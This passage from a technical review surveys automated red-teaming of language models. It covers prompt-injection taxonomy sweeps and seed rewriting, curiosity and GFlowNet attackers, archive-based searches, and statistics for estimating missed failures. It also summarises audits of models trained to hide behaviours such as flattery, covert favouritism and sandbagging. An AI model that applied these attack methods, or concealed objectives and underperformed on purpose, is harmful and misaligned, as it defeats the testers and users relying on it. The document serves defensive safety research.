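Their own program, AutoPI, makes an attacker go through all 132 sub-techniques of their taxonomy. For each one, a language model gets a definition and an example and writes a single line that uses the technique in the current scenario. The full version then rewrites each failed line three times, using a judge's explanation of why it failed. Including an opening attempt that uses one fixed attack from the benchmark, the total is 529.

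The same program can also spend its budget on rewriting that one fixed attack, called the *seed*. Damianakis and Psounis compared the two strategies on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with Qwen3.6-35B as both the attacker and the target. Each had up to 529 attempts at each of nearly 950 scenarios:

| | Sweep of the taxonomy | Rewriting the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios broken | 42.9% | 67.0% |
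| Techniques with a success, out of 34 | 31 | 20 |
| Techniques with a success by attempt 100 | 24 | 20 |

Rewriting the seed broke many more scenarios than the sweep did, but 99% of its successes kept at least one of the seed's techniques, and it found no new technique after attempt 100. The sweep was still finding new techniques later in the run, though it used most of its attempts on techniques that did not work in the scenario at hand. Forced exploration here gave up more than a third of the scenarios that rewriting could break, a far larger loss than 1% of a budget.

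Running both strategies in full broke 70.6% of the scenarios, while rewriting alone, with a slightly larger budget, broke 68.2%. The sweep therefore added only about two dozen scenarios, but it raised the number of successful techniques from 20 to 32. It adds little for a team that wants to know which scenarios are vulnerable, but is much more useful for training a model against every technique that works, because blocking only the original 20 would leave at least 12 others.

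An attacker trained by reinforcement learning used about as narrow a range of techniques as rewriting the seed did. Climbing the Hill, another recent system, broke about twice as many scenarios as the sweep but succeeded with only 21 techniques, and more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. The sweep still had a wider range when the researchers compared 98 successes from each attacker. It averaged 22.9 techniques, compared with 16.5 for Climbing the Hill and 20.4 for PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies before it attacks.

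The counts favour the sweep because the researchers used the same taxonomy to generate its attacks and to measure their range. Claude Opus 5.5 removed part of this bias by labelling the successful attacks from their text alone, without being told which attacker wrote them. The researchers also compared the attacks using two numerical representations of their meaning, which don't depend on the taxonomy. The sweep's successes were the most varied on scenarios that the seed could not break by itself. Over all the scenarios, PIMiner's successes were as varied as the sweep's by one representation and more varied by the other.

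On harder tests, the differences are too small to support firm conclusions. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the sweep broke 6 of 97 scenarios, rewriting the seed also broke 6, and the two trained attackers broke 5 each. The unchanged seed had already broken 4. The sweep's six successes involved nine techniques, compared with five for rewriting, but a single scenario can add several techniques to the count. On a second benchmark, where the unchanged seed broke none of the 41 scenarios, the sweep broke 14 and rewriting broke 12. These results are consistent with the larger experiment and suggest rewriting loses its advantage when the starting attack is weak.

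### A list has its author's prior

In a sweep, whoever wrote the list decides what to try, rather than the model. Damianakis and Psounis tried to reduce this dependence on the list's author by deriving their six classes of attack from a theory of how a language model turns text into behaviour. In their theory, a model makes six decisions, such as which source a text came from and whether to treat it as an instruction, and each class of attack subverts one of them. They compared their classes with 44 earlier classification schemes and with thousands of records from a collection of 444,498 attack instructions.

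This should leave fewer gaps than a list of known tricks. But the theory could be incomplete, and the collection contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Damianakis and Psounis call the coverage of their six classes a hypothesis that new attacks could refute, and they plan to update the taxonomy as such attacks appear.

Their taxonomy also deliberately classifies only how an attacker builds a text, not where the text appears or what the attacker wants. A complete sweep would therefore miss a flaw that depends on planting the text in an unusual place, unless the benchmark happened to use that place.

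Combinations of techniques are a larger gap. The typical template in the collection of real attacks combines three techniques from two classes, but each line in the AutoPI sweep uses only one sub-technique by design. The 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 possible pairs and about 375,000 possible sets of three. Trying each pair once would take more than 16 times the full budget of 529 attempts per scenario. The sweep can find a flaw that requires two techniques only if the model happens to add the second one without being told to.

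Even for the techniques on the list, a sweep guarantees only that the model is told to use them, not that it writes a good attack. In AutoPI the same model writes every line, and a line sometimes uses a different technique from the one the program specified. Three techniques (splitting text into fragments, rewording it and appealing to emotion) never succeeded for the sweep but succeeded for at least one of the other attackers. The sweep may have stopped at an earlier success before it reached them, or the model may have written them poorly. In the second case, the failure mass is the model's chance of writing a working version when asked multiplied by the technique's share of the budget. If that chance is one in 10,000, four attempts per scenario will almost never reveal that the target is vulnerable.

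### Exploring and exploiting in the same run

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), whose explore-only and exploit-only results came up at the start, normally combines an explore expert and an exploit expert, both played by a language model. The explore expert proposes tests of consequences, places and routes that the system has not yet confirmed. The exploit expert repeats known successes, repairs attempts that partly worked and checks whether they carry over to new settings. A shared map records which routes through the target have worked, were blocked or remain untested. Each expert can propose up to eight tests in each of eight rounds.

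They count a vulnerability as a distinct combination of a harmful consequence, a method and a place where the attacker plants text:

| | Share of tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit expert only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore expert only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Adding the explore expert to the exploit expert quadrupled the number of vulnerabilities and also raised the success rate. New discoveries probably gave the exploit expert better material than it had when working alone, when it could use only the candidates from an initial study of the target.

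The gain from adding the exploit expert to the explore expert is less certain. Each expert makes eight proposals per round, so a run with both could include twice as many tests as a run with one. Doubling the explore expert's own tests might also have raised its total from 81 to 96 or more. The much larger difference between 24 and 81 is more reliable evidence because each of those runs used a single expert.

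The experts could not compensate for a weak proposer. He and colleagues measured how evenly the confirmed vulnerabilities were spread over the types of consequence, with 1 being perfectly even. The score was 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker and 0.59 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, although both used the same two experts and rules. An instruction to explore changes what a model writes, but the model still relies on its own judgment of what is unexplored.

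ASPIRE also chooses parts of the scenario that other attackers leave fixed, including the user's harmless request and the harmful consequence. On AgentDojo, two attackers that only rewrote the planted text succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests against the same target. The comparison is uneven because ASPIRE could look for requests and consequences that made an attack easier. But it does illustrate that if a flaw appears only when the user asks for something outside the benchmark's list, an attacker that keeps the listed requests cannot find it, however many wordings it tries.

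### Choosing a second proposer

By the formula at the start of this section, a second proposer is more useful when it gives high probability to classes the main proposer neglects. A candidate's overall success rate is a poor measure of this. Suppose two candidates are each tried on 1,000 tests. Candidate A succeeds 200 times, all in classes the main proposer has already found. Candidate B succeeds only 10 times, but 4 of those are in new classes. The reserve should go to candidate B.

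Another language model is the easiest source to add. It may refuse different requests and have different habits, but much of its training text probably resembles the first model's, so a class that one model rates as improbable may be improbable for both. Changing the search method can also help. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated red team that uses several search methods. One, Actor Critic, uses the target's probability scores, while another, adapted from Tree of Attacks with Pruning, uses only the target's text. Both search in natural language, so they could both miss attacks that don't read as language.

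Mutation, which makes small random or guided changes to existing attacks, can produce misspellings and odd symbols that a language model would hardly ever sample, but its results tend to stay close to the original attacks. Damianakis and Psounis expect different techniques to lie in separate regions that small edits seldom connect. The seed-rewriting results are consistent with this, although a language model made those edits. Mutation is therefore better for exploring near a known failure than for finding a distant one.

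Gradient search uses the target model's internal calculations to find token changes that make a harmful reply more probable. Because it doesn't rely on a language model to propose plausible text, it can find meaningless strings to which any proposer would assign almost no probability. The tester needs access to the target's weights, or to a similar open model whose weaknesses the target shares. AutoPI has no gradient optimiser. Its taxonomy includes an entry for meaningless strings, but its language model can only imitate their general form, so the sweep lists the technique but does little to test it.

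Wallace and colleagues did not treat their trained attacker's higher success rate as proof that it was better than people in general, partly because people can change the scenario itself. Google uses specialist human red teams and outside programmes to look for new attacks on its Workspace office software. In one public competition against a live defence, participants used disguised text, false sources and social pressure far more often than standard attack collections do, which suggests that a catalogue built from those collections would have under-tested the attacks people chose.

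Most human attempts fail too. Damianakis and Psounis found that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public competitions achieved their goal. Human attempts are also slow to produce. Reserving 1% of a 100,000-test run for people would mean 1,000 tests, or about 83 hours of work at five minutes each. A red team can use that time better by asking people for new kinds of attack and new scenarios, and having the main proposer write the variations. Once the proposer has a working example in its prompt, it may no longer assign that kind of attack a low probability.

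## Diversity bonuses and archives

Forced exploration uses part of the test budget on tests that the main proposer would not have chosen. A *diversity bonus* instead changes what the main proposer chooses, by adding reward for tests that differ from earlier ones. Tava's attackers lost more than a third of their variety when trained on success alone, so rewarding variety is an obvious countermeasure. Whether it finds improbable failures depends on what counts as different, and on whether the proposer ever writes a different test for the bonus to reward.

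### A reward for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, borrowed the idea of curiosity from other work on reinforcement learning, where programs earn extra reward for reaching something new. Their attacker was GPT-2, a small early language model with 137 million parameters. Training maximises the average of

*r*(x) − β ln(*p*(x)/*q*(x)) − λ ln *p*(x) + Σ λᵢ *B*ᵢ(x).

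The first two terms are the reward for success and the KL penalty from ordinary training. The third, an entropy bonus, pays the attacker for being less predictable. Each *B* is a novelty reward with its own weight. One of them falls as a test shares more word sequences with earlier tests, a measure called Self-BLEU. The other compares φ(x), the list of numbers that represents a test's meaning (its *embedding*), with those of earlier tests:

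*B*(x) = −Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′)), over all earlier tests x′,

where the cosine is 1 for texts with the same representation and near 0 for unrelated ones. An attack therefore earns less each time the attacker repeats it, even if it still works.

The entropy bonus has a simple effect on the prior. Without the novelty rewards, the best distribution is proportional to

*q*(x)^(β/(β + λ)) × exp(*r*(x)/(β + λ)).

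If λ equals β, this takes the square root of the starting probabilities, so if one of two equally successful tests starts out 40,000 times as likely as the other, it ends up only 200 times as likely. But it also makes improbable nonsense more likely, as a higher temperature does. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the entropy bonus alone raised diversity only slightly, and adding novelty rewards raised it much further. Against two older instruction-following models, attackers trained with both bonuses drew out more toxic replies than attackers trained without them, so rewarding novelty does not always reduce success.

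They also found 196 prompts to which Llama 2 7B, a model with safety training, gave replies that a classifier rated as toxic. The classifier may be wrong about many of these. One of the paper's examples is a reply denying that college football is a real activity, which was rated 51% likely to be toxic. Another, rated 94%, says that a language model can't become a doctor. Both replies are odd but hardly toxic. A novelty reward pushes the attacker to find new ways to score highly, and some of those will work by fooling the classifier.

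### Sampling in proportion to reward

An attacker that only maximises reward has no reason to keep its second-best attack. If two attacks earn 1.0 and 0.9, it should always use the better one. An attacker that samples in proportion to reward would use them 53% and 47% of the time. The GFlowNets that Yun and colleagues used in their repeated attacks on a retrained target work this way. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, had applied them to red-teaming earlier, with the score

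*R*(x) = exp(average of ln *t* / β) × *q*(x)^(1/γ),

where *t* is the classifier's probability that the target's reply is toxic. The training loss has the same form as in Yun and colleagues' later work and pushes the attacker towards *p*(x) = *R*(x)/*Z*, where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The last factor in the score reintroduces the prior. With γ = 1, two equally successful tests keep their ratio of 40,000 to 1, and with γ = 2 it falls to 200 to 1, as it does with the entropy bonus. Lee and colleagues included this factor to keep the attacks natural, because a simple filter can catch gibberish. They illustrate the drawback with three grammatical requests that all scored close to the maximum for toxicity but whose prior factors had logarithms of about −26, −83 and −88. An attacker that sampled exactly in proportion to *R* would write the most probable request about 7 × 10²⁴ times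 as often as the next most probable.

The training procedure gives rare successes a better chance than the formula does, because on average half the training tests come from a store of earlier ones. In a second stage, Lee and colleagues fine-tune the original model on the successful tests, all weighted equally. However, they exclude successful tests that the original model rates below a set probability threshold.

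In one comparison, they trained attackers against Gemma 2B and then tried 1,024 prompts from each on Gemma and on Llama 2 7B. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Training method | Success against Gemma 2B | Success against Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 98.5% | 0% |
| Curiosity reward | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 5.2% |
| GFlowNet with second stage | 85.2% | 27.4% |

The reward-only attacker wrote almost the same prompt every time, and that prompt did not work on Llama. Among attackers trained directly against Llama, the curious attacker had more varied prompts than the two-stage attacker, with an average distance of 0.85 compared with 0.68. But none of the curious attacker's prompts worked, while 62.7% of the two-stage attacker's did.

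That zero seems to contradict the 196 prompts that Hong and colleagues found. The difference may come from the judges, since Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard, which detects unsafe content and would probably not flag a strange remark about football. Tuning may also have contributed, because Lee and colleagues were testing a rival's method, and Hong and colleagues warn that the novelty weight may need tuning for each model and task.

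Later work has made GFlowNet attackers easier to train. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, report that noisy rewards speed up mode collapse. They compare tests in pairs so that they don't need to estimate *Z*. If *p*(x) = *R*(x)/*Z* for every test, then ln *p*(x) − ln *R*(x) is the same for both tests in a pair, and *Z* cancels. The ideal distribution stays the same, including any prior in the score. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) describes 12 experiments in Turkish and English with high success rates, but lists the similarity of the attacks as a weakness.

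### An archive with a cell for each kind of attack

*Quality-diversity search* keeps a collection of good solutions that differ from one another. The usual algorithm, MAP-Elites, which *RainbowPlus* (2025) summarizes, divides the possible solutions into a grid. It picks a stored solution, changes it at random and finds which cell the result belongs in. If that cell is empty or holds a worse solution, the algorithm stores the new one there.

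Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, adapted this to attacks on language models, with a grid of 10 risk categories by 10 attack styles. Each round has four steps:

1. The program picks a stored prompt and, separately, a cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the cell's risk category and once to fit its style.
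3. The program discards the result if its wording is too close to the original's. Otherwise, it sends the result to the target.
4. A judge compares the target's reply with the reply to the prompt already in that cell, and the program keeps whichever prompt drew the less safe reply.

Choosing the cell in advance forces the model to explore, and Samvelyan and colleagues did it partly because the model might otherwise neglect whole categories. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against Llama 2 7B and 98% against two less guarded models.

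The grid can be full even when many of the attacks are nearly identical. When the researchers removed the check on wording, which had discarded about a quarter of the new prompts, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%. But Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, also rose from 0.42 to 0.79, because the program was putting nearly the same prompt in many cells. The program also files each prompt under the style it asked for without checking that the prompt uses that style. The measured success rate also depends heavily on the judge. In a test on 100 specific harmful behaviours, Llama Guard counted successes for 41 and the benchmark's own classifier for only 7.

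Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combined the grid with a trained attacker. They used 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells, and shared the styles among four attackers. The program asks an attacker for a certain category and style, and pays it

P(category) × P(style) × toxicity,

where judges estimate how likely the attack and reply are to fit the request. The program also keeps a separate store of good attacks for each cell, so common kinds can't crowd out rare ones. Wang and colleagues report 27.6% better coverage than earlier methods and a 26.0% higher total toxicity score over the grid. Their coverage counts every filled cell, even if the attack in it fails, so it is a looser measure than the share of cells with a success.

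Because the reward is a product, it also discourages attacks outside the grid. An attack with a toxicity of 0.9 that fits the requested category with probability 0.9, but the requested style with probability only 0.1, earns 0.08. An attack whose trick is not among the 11 styles can earn a high reward only when the judge mislabels it.

Other researchers have changed the grid. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over combinations of strategy and encoding instead of over text, which makes the search space smaller and the results easier to read. According to *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), earlier work by Mitra found that MAP-Elites uncovered more diverse vulnerabilities in a single model than ordinary evolutionary search did.

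### A bonus needs a test to reward

None of these methods can reward a test that the proposer has not written. If the proposer gives a class of failures a total probability of one in a million, about 96% of runs as long as Tava's would contain no test from that class, so neither the ordinary reward for success nor a diversity bonus would apply. A larger bonus would change which distribution is optimal in theory, but not the chance of writing the first such test. Sampling in proportion to reward also needs a reward to learn from, and an empty archive cell doesn't help if the mutating model can't write a test that fills it.

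The reply is that novelty can move the proposer outward in steps. Suppose a flaw lies four steps away from what the proposer usually writes. When it starts from a test at one step, it writes a test at the next step 1% of the time. Only tests at the fourth step trigger the flaw, and the judge gives the others no partial credit. A search that looks only at success discards all the intermediate tests and has to make the four steps at once. A search that keeps each new kind of test and continues from there can make them one at a time:

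| Steps to the flaw | Average number of tests when the search keeps new kinds | When it starts afresh each time |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps of 1% | 400 | 100 million |
| Three steps of 1% and one of 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Three steps of 1% and one that is impossible | never | never |

Novelty removes the need to make every step at once, but the least probable step still sets the wait.

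The average of 400 tests also depends on there being only one novel direction at each step. If each step offers ten equally novel directions, each with a 1% chance, and only one leads to the flaw, the search has up to 1,111 kinds of test to continue from. Running 300 tests from each would find the flaw about 82% of the time and take up to 333,300 tests, still far fewer than 100 million. If the judge gave partial credit, the search could identify the right direction, and the average would return to 400.

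Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether such stepping stones help. In one experiment, the program looked for quiz questions that the target would answer wrongly. It filled 97% of the grid when it rewrote stored questions and 90% when it wrote each question from scratch, with average question quality of 0.91 and 0.79 respectively. In the safety experiments, the full method also beat a version that ignored stored prompts and one that rewrote prompts only within their own cells. These results are good evidence that intermediate tests help. But most of the grid was not improbable, since writing from scratch filled 90% of it.

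An archive is better suited to long chains than a novelty reward. In curiosity training, an intermediate test loses its novelty as the attacker repeats it, and the attacker may stop writing such tests before it has found the next step. An archive stores the test itself, but the grid must have room for it. In Rainbow Teaming, an intermediate test with no cell of its own has to beat the prompt already in some other cell, and it will usually lose if it fails outright.

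It also matters which earlier attacks a new one is compared with. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which builds on the curiosity method, penalises a successful attack for resembling earlier successes. This discourages repetition, but a failed test gets no reward for being new. In the example with no partial credit, the attacker would get no reward for taking even the first step.

### What the distance measures

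Most diversity scores compare wording or embeddings, and neither corresponds closely to failure classes. Suppose an attacker uses *k* classes equally often. If two tests from the same class are on average a distance *w* apart, and two from different classes a distance *d*, the average distance between tests is

*w*/*k* + *d* × (1 − 1/*k*).

With *w* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.8, an attacker scores 0.55 with two classes, 0.75 with ten and only 0.795 with a hundred. An attacker with one class could score 0.8, higher than all of these, by varying its wording enough. Rare classes barely affect the score. If an attacker with one class starts to use a second in one test out of 1,000, its score rises from 0.300 to 0.301.

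Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) report in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* that attackers trained with a diversity objective tend to exploit this weakness, raising the score without producing the variety it is supposed to measure. Damianakis and Psounis describe the attackers' edits as changing capitalization and adding irrelevant text at the start. These edits make two copies of an attack look different without changing the part that makes it succeed.

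*ToxiPrompt*, by Lee and Lee (2026), shows how much depends on the measure. Its first stage trains the attacker for novelty, using both wording and embeddings, and then paraphrases the best results. Its second stage trains the attacker to draw out toxic replies, with a smaller reward for novelty. To choose the final version, Lee and Lee take the harmonic mean of diversity *D* and toxicity *T*,

2*DT* / (*D* + *T*),

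which is low if either of them is low. They compared it with older methods, including CALM, a 2025 successor to the curiosity method, on the small model Llama 3.2 1B:

| Method | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Average toxicity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.466 | 0.158 | 0.244 |
| GFlowNet | 0.433 | 0.568 | 0.567 |
| CALM | 0.232 | 0.610 | 0.680 |
| ToxiPrompt | 0.030 | 0.651 | 0.779 |

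ToxiPrompt did best on both success and diversity, so greater variety in wording need not reduce success. But the comparison measures diversity only by overlapping word sequences and distinct word pairs. An attacker could get the same scores by finding one class of failure and wording each prompt differently. The novelty reward also compares each prompt only with others in the same batch, so a kind of attack that appears once in every batch would look new each time. Hong and colleagues instead compare each test with everything the attacker has written.

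*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (Beutel et al., 2024) reports the diversity of attacks and of attack styles separately. For prompt injection, its multi-step diversity reward brought the variety of attacks back to nearly the level of an untrained model with one example in its prompt. Here the reward mostly offset the loss of variety from training.

### Paying for a new strategy

A lack of variety also matters when developers use the attacks to train a defence. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with Wen and colleagues' method and added its successful attacks to the training data for a small model, Qwen3 4B. The new attacks clustered around two templates. After training, the model was better at resisting attacks like those in its training data, but the success rate of one family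 of attacks it had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

That family was an exception, as the average success rate across all the unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The rise is a warning that a defence can improve overall while one weakness gets worse, which an average would hide. It doesn't prove that clustering was the cause, because He and colleagues did not train another model on the same number of more varied attacks for comparison.

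They then built a bonus based on comparing strategies. A language model describes in a sentence or two how each attack is meant to make the target obey. The program turns the descriptions into embeddings and uses dictionary learning to look for a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce them. A judge scores how well the known strategies explain each new attack, and the attacker gets a larger bonus when the score is low. Every 50 training steps, the program updates the set using successful attacks that the known strategies explained poorly.

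To test the bonus, they trained a fresh defence on the attacks from each of five phases and tried an unseen family of attacks on it. A fixed set of strategies from the earlier experiment served to measure how familiar the attacks were:

| | Familiarity, first to last phase | Success of the unseen family, first to last phase |
|---|---|---|
| Without the bonus | 0.797 to 0.860 | 20% to 25% |
| With the bonus | 0.777 to 0.659 | 50% to 20% |

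With the bonus, the attacks moved away from known strategies and the defences improved. Part of that improvement reflects a much worse starting point, and the final rates differ by only five points. The finished defence kept each of six adaptive attacks below a 10% success rate, but it had also learned to check whether each action follows from the user's request. In an earlier test, adding such reasoning had cut the success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%, so the finished defence's low rates can't be attributed to the varied attacks alone.

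According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google similarly rewards its Gemini 4 red-teaming system for finding new ways to manipulate the target, not for new wordings. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses no preset grid, but it groups attacks by the compatibility of their text, so it could still count a new wording as a new kind of attack.

On this evidence, bonuses for unusual wording or distant embeddings mainly produce new wordings, and reach a new failure class only when the search gets there through texts that look different. Entropy bonuses and GFlowNets keep more of the known attacks in use, but don't specifically reward the attacker for finding unknown ones. A grid is better for reaching neglected classes that have already been named. A bonus for strategies that known ones can't explain is the most promising way to reach unnamed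 classes, but the direct evidence comes from one small model, and the language model that describes the strategies has to recognise a new strategy.

All of these bonuses work better with a second proposer. In the one-in-a-million example, suppose the tester gives 10% of the tests to a second proposer that writes the missing step once in 100 attempts. That step then takes about 1,000 tests on average instead of a million. The archive can keep the result, and the main proposer can continue from it.

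## Estimating what the search has missed

Second proposers and archives help a search find more failures, but they don't show how many are left. Testers can estimate that from results they already have. Each estimate applies to a particular distribution, often the proposer's own, and leaves out any failures to which that distribution gives zero probability.

### Failures seen only once

If many types of failure have turned up only once, others just as rare have probably not turned up yet. The *Good-Turing estimator* puts a number on this:

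chance that the next test shows a new type ≈ *f*₁ / *n*,

where *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once in *n* tests. If a red team has seen 24 types of failure exactly once in 1,000 tests, the next test from the same proposer has about a 2.4% chance of showing a new type. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented estimators of this kind during the Second World War, while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher.

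The formula works because a test removed at random from the 1,000 is equivalent to a fresh draw made after the other 999. The chance that the removed test showed a type missing from the others is 24 in 1,000, so a fresh draw has about the same chance of showing a new type. The argument assumes that the tests are independent draws from one distribution and that each shows at most one type.

The result estimates the total probability of the missing types, not how many there are. Suppose a target has 65 types of failure, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a given test. After 1,000 tests, about 24 types will have appeared once and about 24 not at all. If the target instead has 24,000 types, each with a one in a million chance, about 24 will again have appeared once, but nearly 24,000 will be missing. The estimate is 2.4% in both cases, and both are correct. The number of types seen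 twice helps distinguish the cases, since it would be about 12 in the first and almost certainly zero in the second.

How the tester groups failures matters here too. If the tester counts every wording as its own type, each failing test is a type seen once, and the estimate equals the overall failure rate. A judge's false alarms can also inflate the estimate if each one looks like a new kind of failure. A class that the proposer can't write adds nothing to the estimate, because the proposer's next test has no chance of showing it.

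### How software testers use it

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Many fuzzing runs find no bugs, so there are no bug types to count. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) therefore applies the estimator to what each input makes the program do, such as which parts of the code are run. In one run, the estimated chance of discovering something new was 7 in a million after 12 hours and 0.8 in a million after a day.

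Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, set out how this relates to bugs:

chance of a new bug ≤ chance of anything new ≤ expected number of new things.

Good-Turing estimates the probability that the next input will reach new code, but the estimate can be far too high when one input reaches many new pieces of code together. Lee and Böhme give an invented example in which the 100th input enters a long, rarely used branch, and the number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, though a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reach at least one such element. There are three, so their estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of Good-Turing's. The same correction would suit red-teaming, where a single conversation can reveal several types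 of failure.

Red teams have no agreed equivalent of code coverage. They could count kinds of reply or sequences of actions, but the upper bound holds only if every undiscovered failure would add something new to the count. A failure in a conversation much like hundreds of harmless ones might not add anything.

A fuzzer also can't find bugs outside its search space, just as a sampler can't draw from outside the support of its proposal distribution. *Reachable Coverage*, by Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, makes this point and defines reachable code as the code inside a particular fuzzer's search space. Böhme's *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies its risk estimate only to attackers who have similar or fewer resources than the tester and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. An attacker whose proposer favours different inputs may have a much better chance of finding a bug.

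### When the search adapts

Many modern fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and build on them, so their chance of finding a particular bug rises during the run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this *adaptive bias*. They found that estimators designed for a fixed distribution substantially underestimate the residual risk, so an engineer who relies on them may stop fuzzing orders of magnitude too early.

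An archive of attacks can have the same effect. In the earlier example of a flaw four steps away, the chance of reaching it rises from 1 in 100 million per test to 1% once the archive holds a test three steps along. Nobody could have predicted this rise from the early tests' failures.

A different problem arises if training narrows the attacker to two tricks, each used hundreds of times in its latest 1,000 tests. No failure type appears just once, so the estimate is zero. That is about right for the attacker's next test, but the target may still have other flaws that these tricks don't expose. To avoid both problems, a tester can stop training the attacker, draw a separate batch of tests from it or from another fixed proposer, and use only that batch for the estimate.

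### Overlap between two searchers

*Capture-recapture* uses two searchers instead of one. The name comes from ecology, where biologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If one searcher finds *n*₁ failures, another finds *n*₂, and *k* of them are the same, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *k*.

Suppose one searcher finds 30 failures (*n*₁), a second finds 20 (*n*₂), and 10 of these are the same (*k*). The second searcher found a third of the first searcher's failures, so its 20 are presumably a third of the total, which gives an estimate of 60. Together they have found 40, which leaves about 20 to find. The Chapman estimate, a common variant for small samples, is (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*k* + 1) − 1, or about 58 here.

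Software engineers have long used this method to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect the same design. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 review sessions but couldn't check the estimates because the true number of defects was unknown.

The method assumes that a failure which is easy for one searcher is no easier than average for the other. Let *a* and *b* be the two searchers' chances of finding a given failure. Across all the failures, the estimate comes out at about

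true total × (average *a* × average *b*) / (average of *a* × *b*).

If both searchers favour the same failures, the average of the products exceeds the product of the averages, and the estimate is too low. Two language models with similar training will probably have this problem. The next table shows four situations in which the searchers find 30 and 20 failures:

| How the searchers differ | True total | Average overlap | Estimate |
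|---|---|---|---|
| Neither favours any failure | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Both favour the same half | 60 | 13.3 | 45 |
| They favour opposite halves | 60 | 6.7 | 90 |
| Neither favours any of 60 failures, and neither can write tests for 940 others | 1,000 | 10 | 60 |

In the second row, one searcher finds 25 failures in one half and 5 in the other, while its partner finds 15 and 5. The third row swaps the partner's two numbers. The last row produces the same results as the first, so no analysis of those results could tell them apart. With two searchers, the tester has only three counts (found by one, found by the other, and found by both), which are not enough to estimate both the total and the dependence between the searchers. A third searcher adds information, but not about failures that none of the three can reach.

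Errors in the lists can also inflate the estimate. If one searcher has a complete and correct list, but only 80% of the other's reports are real, the estimate is 25% too high. If the tester fails to match two descriptions of the same flaw, the estimate rises too, because the measured overlap is smaller.

Testers are already trying the method on AI systems. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for applying it to incomplete logs. The paper also cites VSAT, which uses the method to estimate the completeness of language models' security audits of web applications. A red team would do better to compare a model's findings with those of human testers than with those of a second, similar model. In Perez and colleagues' work, the humans and the model missed different failures, which suggests they share fewer blind spots, though the estimate could then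 be too high.

### Planting failures on purpose

Another way to measure a search is to plant failures in the target and count how many the search recovers. If it recovers 8 of 20 planted failures and finds 12 natural ones, and the two kinds are equally easy to find, the target has about 12 / 0.4 = 30 natural failures. If natural failures are half as easy to find, it has about 60. The planted failures take the place of a second searcher's findings, so the people who plant them choose how they are distributed.

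The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 was an early large test for language models. The organisers trained models to produce certain outputs in response to secret trigger texts, and contestants tried to recover the triggers. They found many texts that produced the outputs, but few of the planted triggers. A search can therefore expose a bad behaviour without finding the trigger its developers planted, so testers have to decide whether to count behaviours or triggers.

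More recent studies hide whole behaviours in models and test whether auditors can find them. In one 2025 game, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. In another, access to models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) summarise both games in *AuditBench* and present a much larger test. They gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours each, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country's interests, and trained them not to admit it. They implanted each behaviour in two ways and trained against confession in two ways, which made 56 models.

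An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. Three extra ways of prompting the target made no difference when the agent had to write the prompts itself, but helped a great deal when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for it:

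| Extra tool | Agent writes the prompts | Second model writes varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing plain text | 34.5% to 35.0% | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation | 34.5% to 35.0% | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the target's reply | 34.5% to 35.0% | 51.6% |

The agent never used the plain-text tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Forced exploration is meant to correct this neglect, and it did so here.

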